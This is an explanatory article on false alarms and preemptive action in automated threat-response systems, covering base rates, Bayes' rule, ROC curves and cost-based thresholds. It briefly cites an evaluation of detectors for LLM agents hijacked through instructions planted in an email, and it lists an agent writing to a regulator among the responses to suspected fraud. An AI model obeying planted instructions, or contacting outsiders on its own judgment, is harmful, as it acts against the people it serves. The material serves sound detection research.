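# False alarms and preemptive intervention by automated threat-response systems

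## What automated threat response is and the two ways it goes wrong

Automated threat response uses software to watch for signs of harm and to act, or prompt people to act, before the harm occurs. Email providers use it against stolen passwords, armed forces against missile attack, and online platforms against posts that incite violence. Because the signs are rarely conclusive, such a system will sometimes act when there is no threat, which is a false alarm, and sometimes fail to act against a real one, which is a miss. How often it makes each error depends partly on the quality of the evidence and partly on how suspicious a case must look before the system responds, which people decide when they set it up.

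### From observation to review

In these systems, software observes something, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result, and afterwards somebody reviews what happened. Handling a suspicious login involves all five steps. In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) studied 31.3 million login attempts made over about a year at a service of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor.

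A correct password doesn't prove that the account's owner is logging in, because attackers try leaked passwords on many websites. So the software also checks the login's network address, browser and device. It calculates a risk score by comparing how often each of these values appears in all users' logins with how often it appears in this user's own. If a certain browser accounts for 20% of all logins but only 2% of this user's, a login from that browser multiplies the score by ten.

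If the score is below the threshold, the user gets in and notices nothing. If it is above, the service refuses entry or asks for further proof of identity, such as access to the user's email account. Some products have several thresholds. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes a system that assigns each sign-in a risk level and lets the customer choose which levels require a second proof of identity.

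Review is the last step. Telenor's security staff identified 87 successful logins as account takeovers. Without their review, nobody would have known about the takeovers, because a thief's successful login looks much like a customer's in the records.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A case is either a real threat or harmless, and the alarm either goes off or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. Drew, Zinar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision*, report all four for a detector that they built at the security company CrowdStrike. It examines queries to the directory in which a company network lists its users and machines. Any employee's account can read this directory, and intruders who have stolen an account often start there, looking for administrators to attack next. On 259,012 test queries, at the middle one of three thresholds,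 the detector produced these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query linked to an attack | 1,321 (hits) | 1,219 (misses) | 2,540 |
| Harmless query | 8,148 (false alarms) | 248,324 (correct silence) | 256,472 |

Two rates summarise the table, one for each row. The hit rate, the share of real threats that set off the alarm, was 52% (1,321 out of 2,540). The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set it off, was 3.2% (8,148 out of 256,472). People often misread the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, which in this test was 86% because harmless cases outnumbered real threats by about a hundred to one.

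The table's division of queries into malicious and innocent is approximate. Drew and colleagues counted an unusual query as malicious if the same user had also set off one of 31 trusted alarms elsewhere on the network within an hour of it. No investigator judged the queries one by one. Some of the 1,219 misses may therefore be innocent queries that happened to fall close to an attack, and some of the false alarms may be attacks that no other alarm caught.

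### Moving the threshold

The same detector, with nothing changed except the threshold, gives quite different results:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarms per customer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 1.1% | 761 | 1,779 | 2,933 | 0.17 |
| Medium | 52% | 3.2% | 1,321 | 1,219 | 8,148 | 0.48 |
| Low | 65% | 6.6% | 1,656 | 884 | 16,849 | 0.99 |

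Each step down the table reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the number added per extra query caught rises. Going from high to medium catches 560 more malicious queries and adds 5,215 false alarms, about nine for each extra query caught. Going from medium to low catches 335 more and adds 8,701 false alarms, about 26 for each. CrowdStrike stopped at one false alarm per customer per day because it feared analysts would lose confidence in the detector.

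Signal detection theory, which dates from 1954, explains the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* assumes that all the evidence about a case can be reduced to a single number. This number is higher on average for real threats than for harmless cases, but the two ranges overlap. If a system responds only above a threshold within that overlap, it will miss some threats and respond to some harmless cases. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more threats, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence, or a better way of scoring it, so that the ranges overlap less.

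The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The three rows above are three points on such a curve. At the bottom left end, the threshold is so high that nothing sets off the alarm, and at the top right end, it is so low that everything does. Young remarks in *Intrusion Detection*, a set of university lecture slides, that it is easy to build a detector that avoids one of the two errors, and setting the threshold at either extreme does this. A detector that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal line between the two ends, while a good one produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

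The area under the curve is a common measure of a detector's quality. Landy shows that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. CrowdStrike's detector reached 0.85, while a simpler statistical model on the same data reached 0.81. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, CrowdStrike's detector also caught more of the malicious queries, 65% compared with 56% for the simpler model.

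But the area also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use. Drew and colleagues tested a third model with the same area as their own, 0.85, but it caught only 58% at that same false-alarm rate. A customer needs the curve to be high at a false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

In the login study, stopping more attackers meant asking legitimate users to prove their identity more often. Wiefling and colleagues simulated attackers who had the right password and imitated the victim's country, browser and device. They then calculated how often the service would have to challenge a typical user with twelve earlier logins on record. To stop 99.9% of the simulated attackers, it would have to challenge that user at every login or every second one. Stopping 99% would require a challenge at every fourth login, and stopping 90% would require one at every twelfth.

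The trade-off between catching attackers and challenging legitimate users gets worse when attackers imitate the victim more closely. In a replay of the 87 real takeovers, a setting that caught 78% of them challenged the typical user at every sixth login, and one that caught 94% did so at every login. The sample is small, though it consists of actual thefts rather than simulated ones. When set to stop 99% of the simulated imitators, the service challenged people who logged in daily about every fourth time and people who logged in weekly or less often almost every time, a difference that a single false-alarm rate for the whole population can hide.

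In *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Scarfone and Mell (2007) observe that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. Microsoft similarly advises its customers that a sign-in policy that responds only to high risk interrupts fewer users but may let an attacker through. The right point on the curve depends on how much harm each error does, which the curve doesn't show.

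### Warning and acting

Some automated systems only report threats, while others also try to stop them. In network security, an intrusion detection system reports suspicious activity to an administrator, and an intrusion prevention system can also try to stop it. Scarfone and Mell list several ways to do this, such as cutting the connection, reconfiguring a firewall to block the attacker, or removing an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest. Administrators can usually switch the preventive features off, so the same product may serve as either kind of system. NIST drafted a revision of Scarfone and Mell's guide in 2012 but never finished it, so their definitions still stand.

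A false alarm takes up the time of the person who checks it if the system only warns, but harms whoever is locked out if the system acts. A system that only warns can also fail when its alarm is correct but nobody responds. Young notes that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a detector or turn it off.

Many responses fall between warning and acting. Asking a user for a second proof of identity is an action, because it delays them, but it also gives the system new evidence about who they are.

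### Acting on imminent and on distant harm

Preemptive intervention, in the broad sense, is action against a suspected harm before it happens. Writers on the ethics of war usually distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks. In the standard view, which Vergara summarises in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, a preemptive attack answers an imminent threat and a preventive attack answers one more remote in time. Most of these writers accept preemptive attacks and reject or doubt preventive ones. Usage varies, and *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in a handbook of international law, uses three terms: "anticipatory" for an attack about to begin, "pre-emptive" for a tangible course of action that will shortly turn into one, and "preventive" for a danger further off.

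The same distinction applies to software. Scarfone and Mell note that reconnaissance on a network may mean an attack is imminent, so blocking an account while it is making suspicious directory queries is preemptive. Closing a customer's account because its general pattern of use resembles that of past fraudsters is preventive.

Vergara objects that nearness in time is the wrong test. Suppose a state has either a 5% chance of being attacked in three days or a 95% chance of being attacked in ten years, and in both cases only an immediate strike would help. The standard view permits the strike only against the unlikely attack, which seems backwards. Vergara proposes to redefine the two words by certainty.

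The example shows that an imminent harm need not be probable, but it is less clear that the words should change their meaning. A designer needs to know both how probable a harm is and how soon it would occur, because probability affects whether to act at all and nearness in time limits how long anyone can spend checking first. Forecasts ten years out with 95% confidence are also hard to get, as Vergara concedes.

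Acting early makes false alarms hard to count. If a system blocks an account and no attack follows, the block may have prevented an attack, or none may have been coming. Misses are also hard to count. In live use, CrowdStrike's analysts examined only the queries that set off an alarm, so Drew and colleagues could not calculate a hit rate outside their test data.

### Five settings

The evidence on how to handle uncertain warnings comes from fields that otherwise have little in common.

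Nuclear missile warning systems use satellites to detect the heat of a launch and radars to track the missiles afterwards. The systems only give warning, and political leaders decide whether to retaliate. No country has yet come under nuclear missile attack, so the record contains false alarms but no correct warnings of an attack.

Intrusion prevention has the opposite problem, which is too much activity to check. Drew and colleagues began with about six billion directory queries from 367 customers over 90 days, and these queries are only one of many things that security software monitors.

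Content takedown is the removal of posts, images and videos that appear to break the law or a platform's rules, often together with a ban on the account. Much of it happens after publication, when the aim is to limit the spread of a harm that has already started.

Companies that run chatbots may look for conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence, and may report some of those users to the police. Once a company makes such a report, called a referral, it does not control how the police respond.

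An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself using files, email and other tools. An agent sorting invoices, for example, might find what looks like fraud. It could then carry on, stop, tell the user or write to a regulator. Developers build most agents for work other than threat response, so there may be no explicit threat score or threshold for acting.

| Setting | Stakes | Number of cases | Time available | Can people undo a mistake? |
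|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile warning | Nuclear war | Few serious warnings | Minutes | Not after a launch |
| Intrusion prevention | Stolen data, interrupted work | Billions of events | Seconds to hours | A wrongful block, usually; a theft of data, no |
| Content takedown | Spread of harmful material, loss of lawful speech | Millions of posts | Minutes to days | Partly: a post can return, its first audience may not |
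| Reports to the police | Injury or death, police action against an innocent person | Few reports from very many conversations | Sometimes hours, often unclear | Seldom |
| AI agents | Continuing fraud or danger, false accusation | Unknown | Often days or more | Not once a message has reached an outsider |

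## Estimating how often an alarm is true

Anyone responding to an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. This likelihood is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that point to a real threat. Precision depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that are real threats.

### Precision from counts

Suppose an online service handles 100,000 logins a day, and thieves with stolen passwords make 10 of them. The service's detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it flags 9 of the 10 malicious logins and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alarms are true, a precision of about 0.9%.

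Bayes' rule turns this calculation into a formula:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The share of all logins that are malicious and flagged is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, and the share that are harmless and flagged is 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.009999. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives 0.0089, so about 0.9% of flagged logins are malicious.

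Most people greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is true because they consider how accurate the detector is but forget how rare the threat is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because for every 10,000 people tested, about 100 healthy people test positive and only about one sick person does.

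The login detector is still informative. Before it runs, a login has a 0.01% chance of being malicious. An alarm raises that chance to 0.9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.001%.

With the same detector and a different base rate, precision can take almost any value:

| Malicious logins per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
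| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

For comparison, Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering article from the payments company, puts fraud at about 1 in every 1,000 payments.

Developers often test detectors on data in which attacks are as common as in the bottom row. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over, for example by planting instructions in an email the agent reads. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable area under the ROC curve, 0.88, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If half the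 cases were attacks, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 80%.

The ROC curve doesn't show this difference because neither of its axes depends on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true one is rarely known exactly. It also notes that a system can raise its base rate by checking only the moments that matter most, such as a request to move money.

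### Precision from odds

Bayes' rule is simpler in odds, which compare the number of real threats with the number of harmless cases. In the login example the odds start at 10 to 99,990, or 1 to 9,999. Any new evidence multiplies them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. For an alarm, it equals the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90% ÷ 1% = 90. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is again a precision of 0.9%. The likelihood ratio for silence is 10% ÷ 99%, or about 0.1, so silence divides the odds of a threat by about ten.

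This form separates the strength of the evidence from the rarity of the threat, and it shows how strong the evidence must be for an alarm to be as likely true as false. The likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. At a hit rate of 90%, that means a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, or nine false alarms a day instead of a thousand.

In *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, Herley and Schechter (2019) apply the likelihood ratio to password-guessing attacks. By their rough figures, failed logins that use one of the 100 most common passwords might account for 95% of malicious requests but only 0.5% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 190. The probability that such a failure is an attack also depends on the malicious share of traffic, which they say can be 50% at some times and 1% at others. The probability is 99.5% when that share is 50%, 66% when it is 1%,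 and under 2% when it is 1 in 10,000, as in the login example.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In 1999, Axelsson used Bayes' rule to argue that the false-alarm rate, more than the hit rate, limits what intrusion detection can achieve. He extended the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and about as many users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day, each describing an action by a user or program. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, from an earlier study of the traces intruders leave, ten records for each. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then treated every ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

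| False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision if the hit rate is 100% | Precision if the hit rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Axelsson calculated the top row and the 2%, and the other figures follow from his formula. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% improves precision only a little, while each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate improves it several times over. He concluded that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, because a security officer who found most alarms false would soon ignore them all.

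Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but they were tested on simulated traffic or on records from a handful of programs, and he left open whether they would do as well in ordinary use.

The arithmetic is sound and applies to any rare threat. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is less certain, because it depends on guesses about how often intruders attack and how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. He also said that a site where intrusions reached 30% of activity would have a serious problem. Large login services now face attacks at roughly that rate. Herley and Schechter cite a report by the internet company Akamai that 43% of the login attempts it saw in November 2017 were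 password guessing. Where attacks are that common, a false-alarm rate of 1% lowers precision only slightly.

### What counts as one case

A base rate is a proportion, so it can change enormously depending on the unit counted. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records.

Using a larger unit, such as the user, would barely change precision at his site. If the site has 24 users and the day's two intrusions involve different accounts, the base rate per user is 2 in 24, or 8%, about four thousand times the per-event rate of 2 in 100,000. But each user generates about 4,200 events a day, and any of them can set off a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, about 4% of innocent users get at least one false alarm in a day. With a hit rate of 70%, precision per user is about 61%, close to the 58% per event, because the false-alarm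 rate has risen along with the base rate.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per event, 98% of innocent users trigger at least one alarm each day. Grouping alarms by user raises precision from 1.4% to about 8%, but that is only the base rate among users, so the alarm no longer distinguishes guilty users from innocent ones. A hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a base rate can be combined in one formula only if all three use the same unit.

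Two reasonable base rates can differ widely, as they do for the Telenor logins that Wiefling and colleagues studied. The 87 known takeovers were among 12.5 million successful logins, or about 1 in 144,000. Among all 31.3 million attempts, including failed ones, the researchers identified about 2.3 million attacks, or 7%. With a likelihood ratio of 90, about 1 in 1,600 alarms would be true at the rate for successful logins, and about 7 in 8 at the rate for all attempts. A service that wants to stop thieves who have the right password needs the rate for successful logins, because the rate for all attempts mostly measures crude attacks from abroad that failed anyway.

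The same set of alarms can yield different precision figures, depending on how people score them. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, re-examined the output of ThreaTrace, a detector that analyzes how programs, files and network connections on a computer interact. In one dataset, ThreaTrace flagged 994 items, of which seven were on its developers' own list of items involved in the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The developers' scoring method also credits detections within two links of a listed item, which raises the precision to 94%. That figure is a fraction of 13,690 items, so it doesn't describe the 994 alarms an analyst would have to read.

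### Why the inputs are hard to measure

The figures in the login example are all known because they are invented. A real service has to estimate its figures from its records, which leave out much of the information it needs.

Staff normally investigate only the alarms, as CrowdStrike's analysts did. In the login example, they would check 1,009 flagged logins, find 9 thieves and leave the other 98,991 logins unchecked. They would know the precision but not the hit rate. If thieves were making 30 logins a day and the detector caught 9, the hit rate would be 30%, but the staff's files would look the same. Anyone who calculated a hit rate from the checked cases alone would get 100%. This distortion is called verification bias, and it arises when whether a case gets checked depends on whether it was flagged.

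Attacks that set off no alarm are sometimes discovered in other ways. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of alerts at the security centre of a US supercomputing institute. Of eleven successful attacks, four set off no relevant alert, and the centre learned of them from the account owners or from other people and tools. The hit rate was therefore at most 7 in 11, since the eleven don't include attacks that nobody noticed.

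Some detections came late. In November 2021 an intruder entered one of the institute's servers at 3:42 in the morning through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines, and an analyst noticed it at 7:11. Without the scanning, there might have been no alert. The attack counts as detected, although the alert came too late to prevent the break-in.

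Inspecting a case doesn't always show whether an alarm was true. A person can tell whether an email is spam by reading it, but Herley and Schechter argue that nobody can tell whether a login request is malicious by looking at it, since it contains little more than a time, a network address and a type of browser. They instead estimate the malicious share of traffic from failed logins. They assume that legitimate users' habits change slowly and that attackers seldom succeed, so a rise in failed logins above the usual proportion is mostly attack traffic. This works for mass password guessing but reveals little about thieves who already have the right password, whose successful logins are assumed to be a small fraction of the total.

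People also disagree about what a false positive is. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed or that the centre blocked | 27% |
| Harmless event that the detector correctly reported | 49% |
| Unexplained | 24% |

The harmless events, which security staff call benign triggers, included scans by testers the institute had hired, old encryption keys on machines it had decided to keep, and notices that logging had failed. If only successful attacks count as true, precision is 0.01%. If failed attempts count too, it is at least 27%, and if every correct report counts, at least 76%. A benign trigger counts here as a false alarm because no threat exists, but a better detector would not remove it, since the detector made no error. The remedy is a list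 of known exceptions, and Yang and colleagues found that the centre's lists were incomplete. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that one of the centre's staff had set up to test the blocking system and never documented.

Acting early makes false alarms hard to count and can make a good detector look useless. Suppose the login service refuses all 1,009 flagged logins. Nine of these come from thieves, who give up, while a tenth thief, whom the detector missed, empties an account. Someone who later compares alarms with thefts will find that no theft followed any of the 1,009 alarms and that the only theft occurred without one. The detector will appear never to have been right, so a manager might switch it off, and the base rate will appear to be 1 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000. The supercomputing institute's figures have a milder form of the same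 problem. An attack that the centre blocks counts as an attempt, so better blocking reduces the share of alerts linked to successful attacks.

Asking for a code from the user's phone preserves more evidence of whether an alarm was true than refusing the login does, because most real owners will supply the code and few thieves will. A missing code isn't conclusive, since some owners will have lost their phones.

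Rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of agent sessions, and none did better than chance on a second collection, although one of them was nearly perfect when trained and tested within the second. Bayes' rule can correct for a new base rate only if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, which they didn't for these detectors. Base rates may also change because attackers respond to the defence.

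### When no real threat has been seen

Some systems have never processed a real threat, but their records still give an upper limit on how common real threats are. If each of *n* independent cases has probability *p* of being a real threat, the chance that none of them is real is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. So after *n* cases with no real threat, the true rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

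A company that has gone 300 days without a break-in can conclude that break-ins happen on no more than about 1% of days. For a missile warning system that has run for 60 years without a real attack, the ceiling is 5% a year. That is still high, since at that rate an attack would be more likely than not within 14 years, but the true figure could be far lower. The rule also assumes the risk is the same every year, whereas the danger of a missile attack is probably concentrated in a few crises.

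The same rule applies to precision. If a system has given 30 alarms, all false, its precision could still be as high as 10%. This record can't be used to estimate the hit rate, because no real threats occurred.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to establish for the same reason. To show that a detector meets Axelsson's requirement of 1 false alarm in 100,000 harmless events, somebody would have to run it on about 300,000 such events, or three days of activity at his imaginary site, without a single alarm.

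Some detectors set their threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless activity. Moon and colleagues point out that a new harmless case then has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of setting off the alarm, provided that it comes from the same source as the *N* cases in the sample. The sample size therefore in effect determines the false-alarm rate. With 999 cases, the expected rate is 0.1%, and by the rule of three it could be 0.3%. In one experiment, Moon and colleagues used only part of a day's harmless data to set the threshold, and the typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464 with no change to the detector.

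### Ways to fill the gaps

The direct way to correct verification bias is to check a random sample of unflagged cases, but the sample must be large when threats are rare. Suppose the login service checks 3,000 unflagged logins, perhaps by phoning the account owners, and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of unflagged logins could still be malicious, which is 99 a day. With 9 thieves caught daily, the hit rate could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To show that the detector misses no more than one thief a day, staff would have to check about 300,000 logins.

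Reviewers can work more efficiently by checking mainly the logins that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and randomly sampling the rest at a lower rate. They then have to weight each group in proportion to its actual size. Complaints and appeals from people the system blocked can reveal false alarms, though many never appeal.

Testers can measure the hit rate without waiting for a real threat by staging attacks and counting how many set off the alarm. Small samples are more useful here because the tester knows which events are attacks. If the detector catches all of 300 staged attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

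Real attackers may not behave like planted ones. In the Telenor data, settings that challenged a typical user at every sixth login stopped 98% of simulated imitators but only 78% of the real takeovers. Axelsson also noted that hit rates fell sharply for new kinds of attack in a large US military test of intrusion detectors. Testers should also record the attacks they plant so that the resulting alarms aren't counted as false.

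A third method is to run the detector without letting it act, so that its warnings can't change the outcome. Wiefling and colleagues did this with stored logins, restoring the data as it stood at each login and recording what the system would have done. A service can do the same with live traffic and compare the alarms with the thefts that follow. This measures performance at the real base rate, and no evidence that an alarm was true is lost because the system prevented the theft.

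Watching without acting lets thefts happen. A service could reduce the harm by letting the detector act on a random nine out of ten alarms and only watching the rest. In the login example, about one extra thief a day would get through, and over a few months the service would learn how many of its alarms were true. A bank that refunds its customers might accept those losses, but no one could justify the same approach for a suspected missile attack or a threat to someone's life. There, operators can only plant tests and study past incidents.

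## Setting a threshold for each possible action

A flagged login in the example above has a 0.9% chance of coming from a thief. Whether the service should respond depends on what it would do. Asking for a second password delays an innocent user by a few seconds, while wiping their laptop could destroy months of work. Each action therefore has its own threshold, the probability of a real threat above which taking the action is better than not taking it.

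### Deriving the threshold

Let *F* be the harm an action does when there is no threat. Let *B* be the net harm it averts when the threat is real, meaning the damage it prevents minus any damage it does itself. If the probability of a real threat is *p*, acting averts *p* × *B* on average and causes (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

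act when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*)

If *F* and *B* are equal, the threshold is 50%. If *B* is nine times *F*, it is 10%.

In odds, the rule is to act when the odds of a real threat are greater than *F* ÷ *B*. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the rule also shows how strong the evidence must be:

act when likelihood ratio > (*F* ÷ *B*) ÷ (odds before the evidence)

The base rate appears only in this last version because *p* already includes it in the others. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) mistakenly counts it twice. In its example, a missed intrusion is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold should be 1 in 11, or 9%. Putting the 1% base rate into the formula again gives 91%, and a system with that threshold would ignore an intrusion with an estimated probability of 90%.

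Computer scientists call this approach cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule, which is to estimate the probability of each possibility and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the same formula, *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*), in medicine, where the doctors Pauker and Kassirer devised it much earlier for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

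The threshold for a single action can differ from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%, which means refusing some large payments that are very probably legitimate.

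Elkan recommends measuring all gains and losses relative to the situation before the decision. If a bank counts the stolen money as a loss when it approves a fraud and again as a saving when it refuses one, *B* will be almost twice as large as it should be.

The rule also requires a probability that is correct for the cases at hand, which a detector's score may not be. Suppose developers train a detector on data in which half the logins are malicious, then use it where 1 login in 10,000 is malicious. A score of 99% then corresponds to a probability of only about 1%. Elkan proves a general formula for correcting the score when the proportion of malicious cases changes.

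### One alarm, three actions

Suppose that entering a second password causes one unit of harm and stopping a thief prevents 999 units. For simplicity, we assume that each of the three actions below stops every thief.

| Action on a flagged login | *F* | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Net result of a day's 1,009 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a second password | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 8,000 units of harm averted |
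| Lock the account | 50 | 4.8% | 500 | 41,000 units of harm done |
| Wipe the user's laptop | 5,000 | 83% | 50,000 | 5 million units of harm done |

At 0.9%, the service should ask for a second password but not lock the account, and the probability is far below the threshold for wiping the laptop. The alarm's likelihood ratio of 90 leads to the same answer.

Each action therefore needs its own threshold. A developer who builds a single threshold into a detector is guessing what customers will do with its alarms. *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) gives the example of an earthquake alert that reaches both a school and a nuclear power plant. Pupils lose almost nothing by getting under their desks, but shutting down a reactor is very expensive, so a shutdown requires much stronger evidence. Similarly, according to *Piloting a new method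 to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Each of these thresholds comes from comparing an action only with doing nothing. In the table, locking an account is never the best choice, because a second password stops just as many thieves and does less harm. Suppose instead that a second password stops only 80% of thieves, averting about 799 units of harm on average, while a lock stops them all. Locking then does 49 more units of harm than the password to an innocent user and averts 200 more when there is a thief, so it is the better choice only when the probability of a thief is above 49 ÷ 249, or about 20%. A service that compared locking only with doing nothing would start locking accounts at 4.8%, when a second password is still the better choice.

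### Why a good alarm can be mostly false

Most people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that failed in a fire could kill them. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this comparison to explain why the body produces so many false alarms, such as panic attacks. When responding does little harm and failing to respond is disastrous, a well-set system will give mostly false alarms.

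Nesse's example is a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile if the chance of a lion is above 1%. *F* is 100 and *B* is 9,900, because running uses 100 calories even when there is a lion. For noises exactly at the threshold, 99% of responses will be false alarms. People also run from louder and clearer noises, which are more often lions, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower than the 99% Nesse gives.

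In the login example, 99% of the requests for a second password go to innocent users, but the requests still prevent about nine times as much harm as they cause.

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated warnings for 10 million earthquakes. The simulated system knew each earthquake's size and location immediately, but shaking at any one place still varies from the forecast by about a factor of two. They considered a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as taking precautions. Acting only when damage was more likely than not reduced this user's losses by 28%, because the system missed 72% of the damaging earthquakes. Acting whenever the chance of damage reached 5% reduced losses by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were false.

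A threshold can be too low even if the system does more good than harm overall. With the values for locking an account, *F* = 50 and *B* = 999, up to about 20 false alarms are acceptable for each real threat caught. At its lowest threshold, CrowdStrike's detector of suspicious directory queries gave about 10 false alarms per real threat caught, which is within that limit. However, lowering the threshold from medium to low added 26 false alarms for each additional threat caught, so the medium threshold is better with these values.

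The smoke detector principle no longer holds when the response is very harmful. Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake warnings would help nuclear plants much, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million. As the harm from responding approaches the harm from the threat, *B* falls towards zero and the threshold rises towards 100%. Nuclear retaliation based on a warning is the extreme case, since a mistaken response would start a nuclear war.

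The principle also fails when the response prevents little harm. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* simulates a factory in which attackers falsify sensor readings and the defence disconnects any sensor it suspects. Disconnecting a sensor by mistake raised the factory's costs by 1% to 13%. Failing to detect a constant false reading from the energy sensor raised them by 33% to 75%, so many false alarms about that sensor would be acceptable. Failing to detect one from the inventory sensor hardly changed costs, so disconnecting that sensor on weak evidence would have almost no benefit.

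### Capping the false-alarm rate

A designer can limit the false-alarm rate and catch as many threats as possible within that limit, instead of weighing the harm done by each error. This is called the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the two statisticians who developed it for testing hypotheses. The usual limit in hypothesis testing is 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. Some limits have a more practical basis. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) suggests a threshold that gives, for example, one false alarm a year, because people may abandon a network that gives many.

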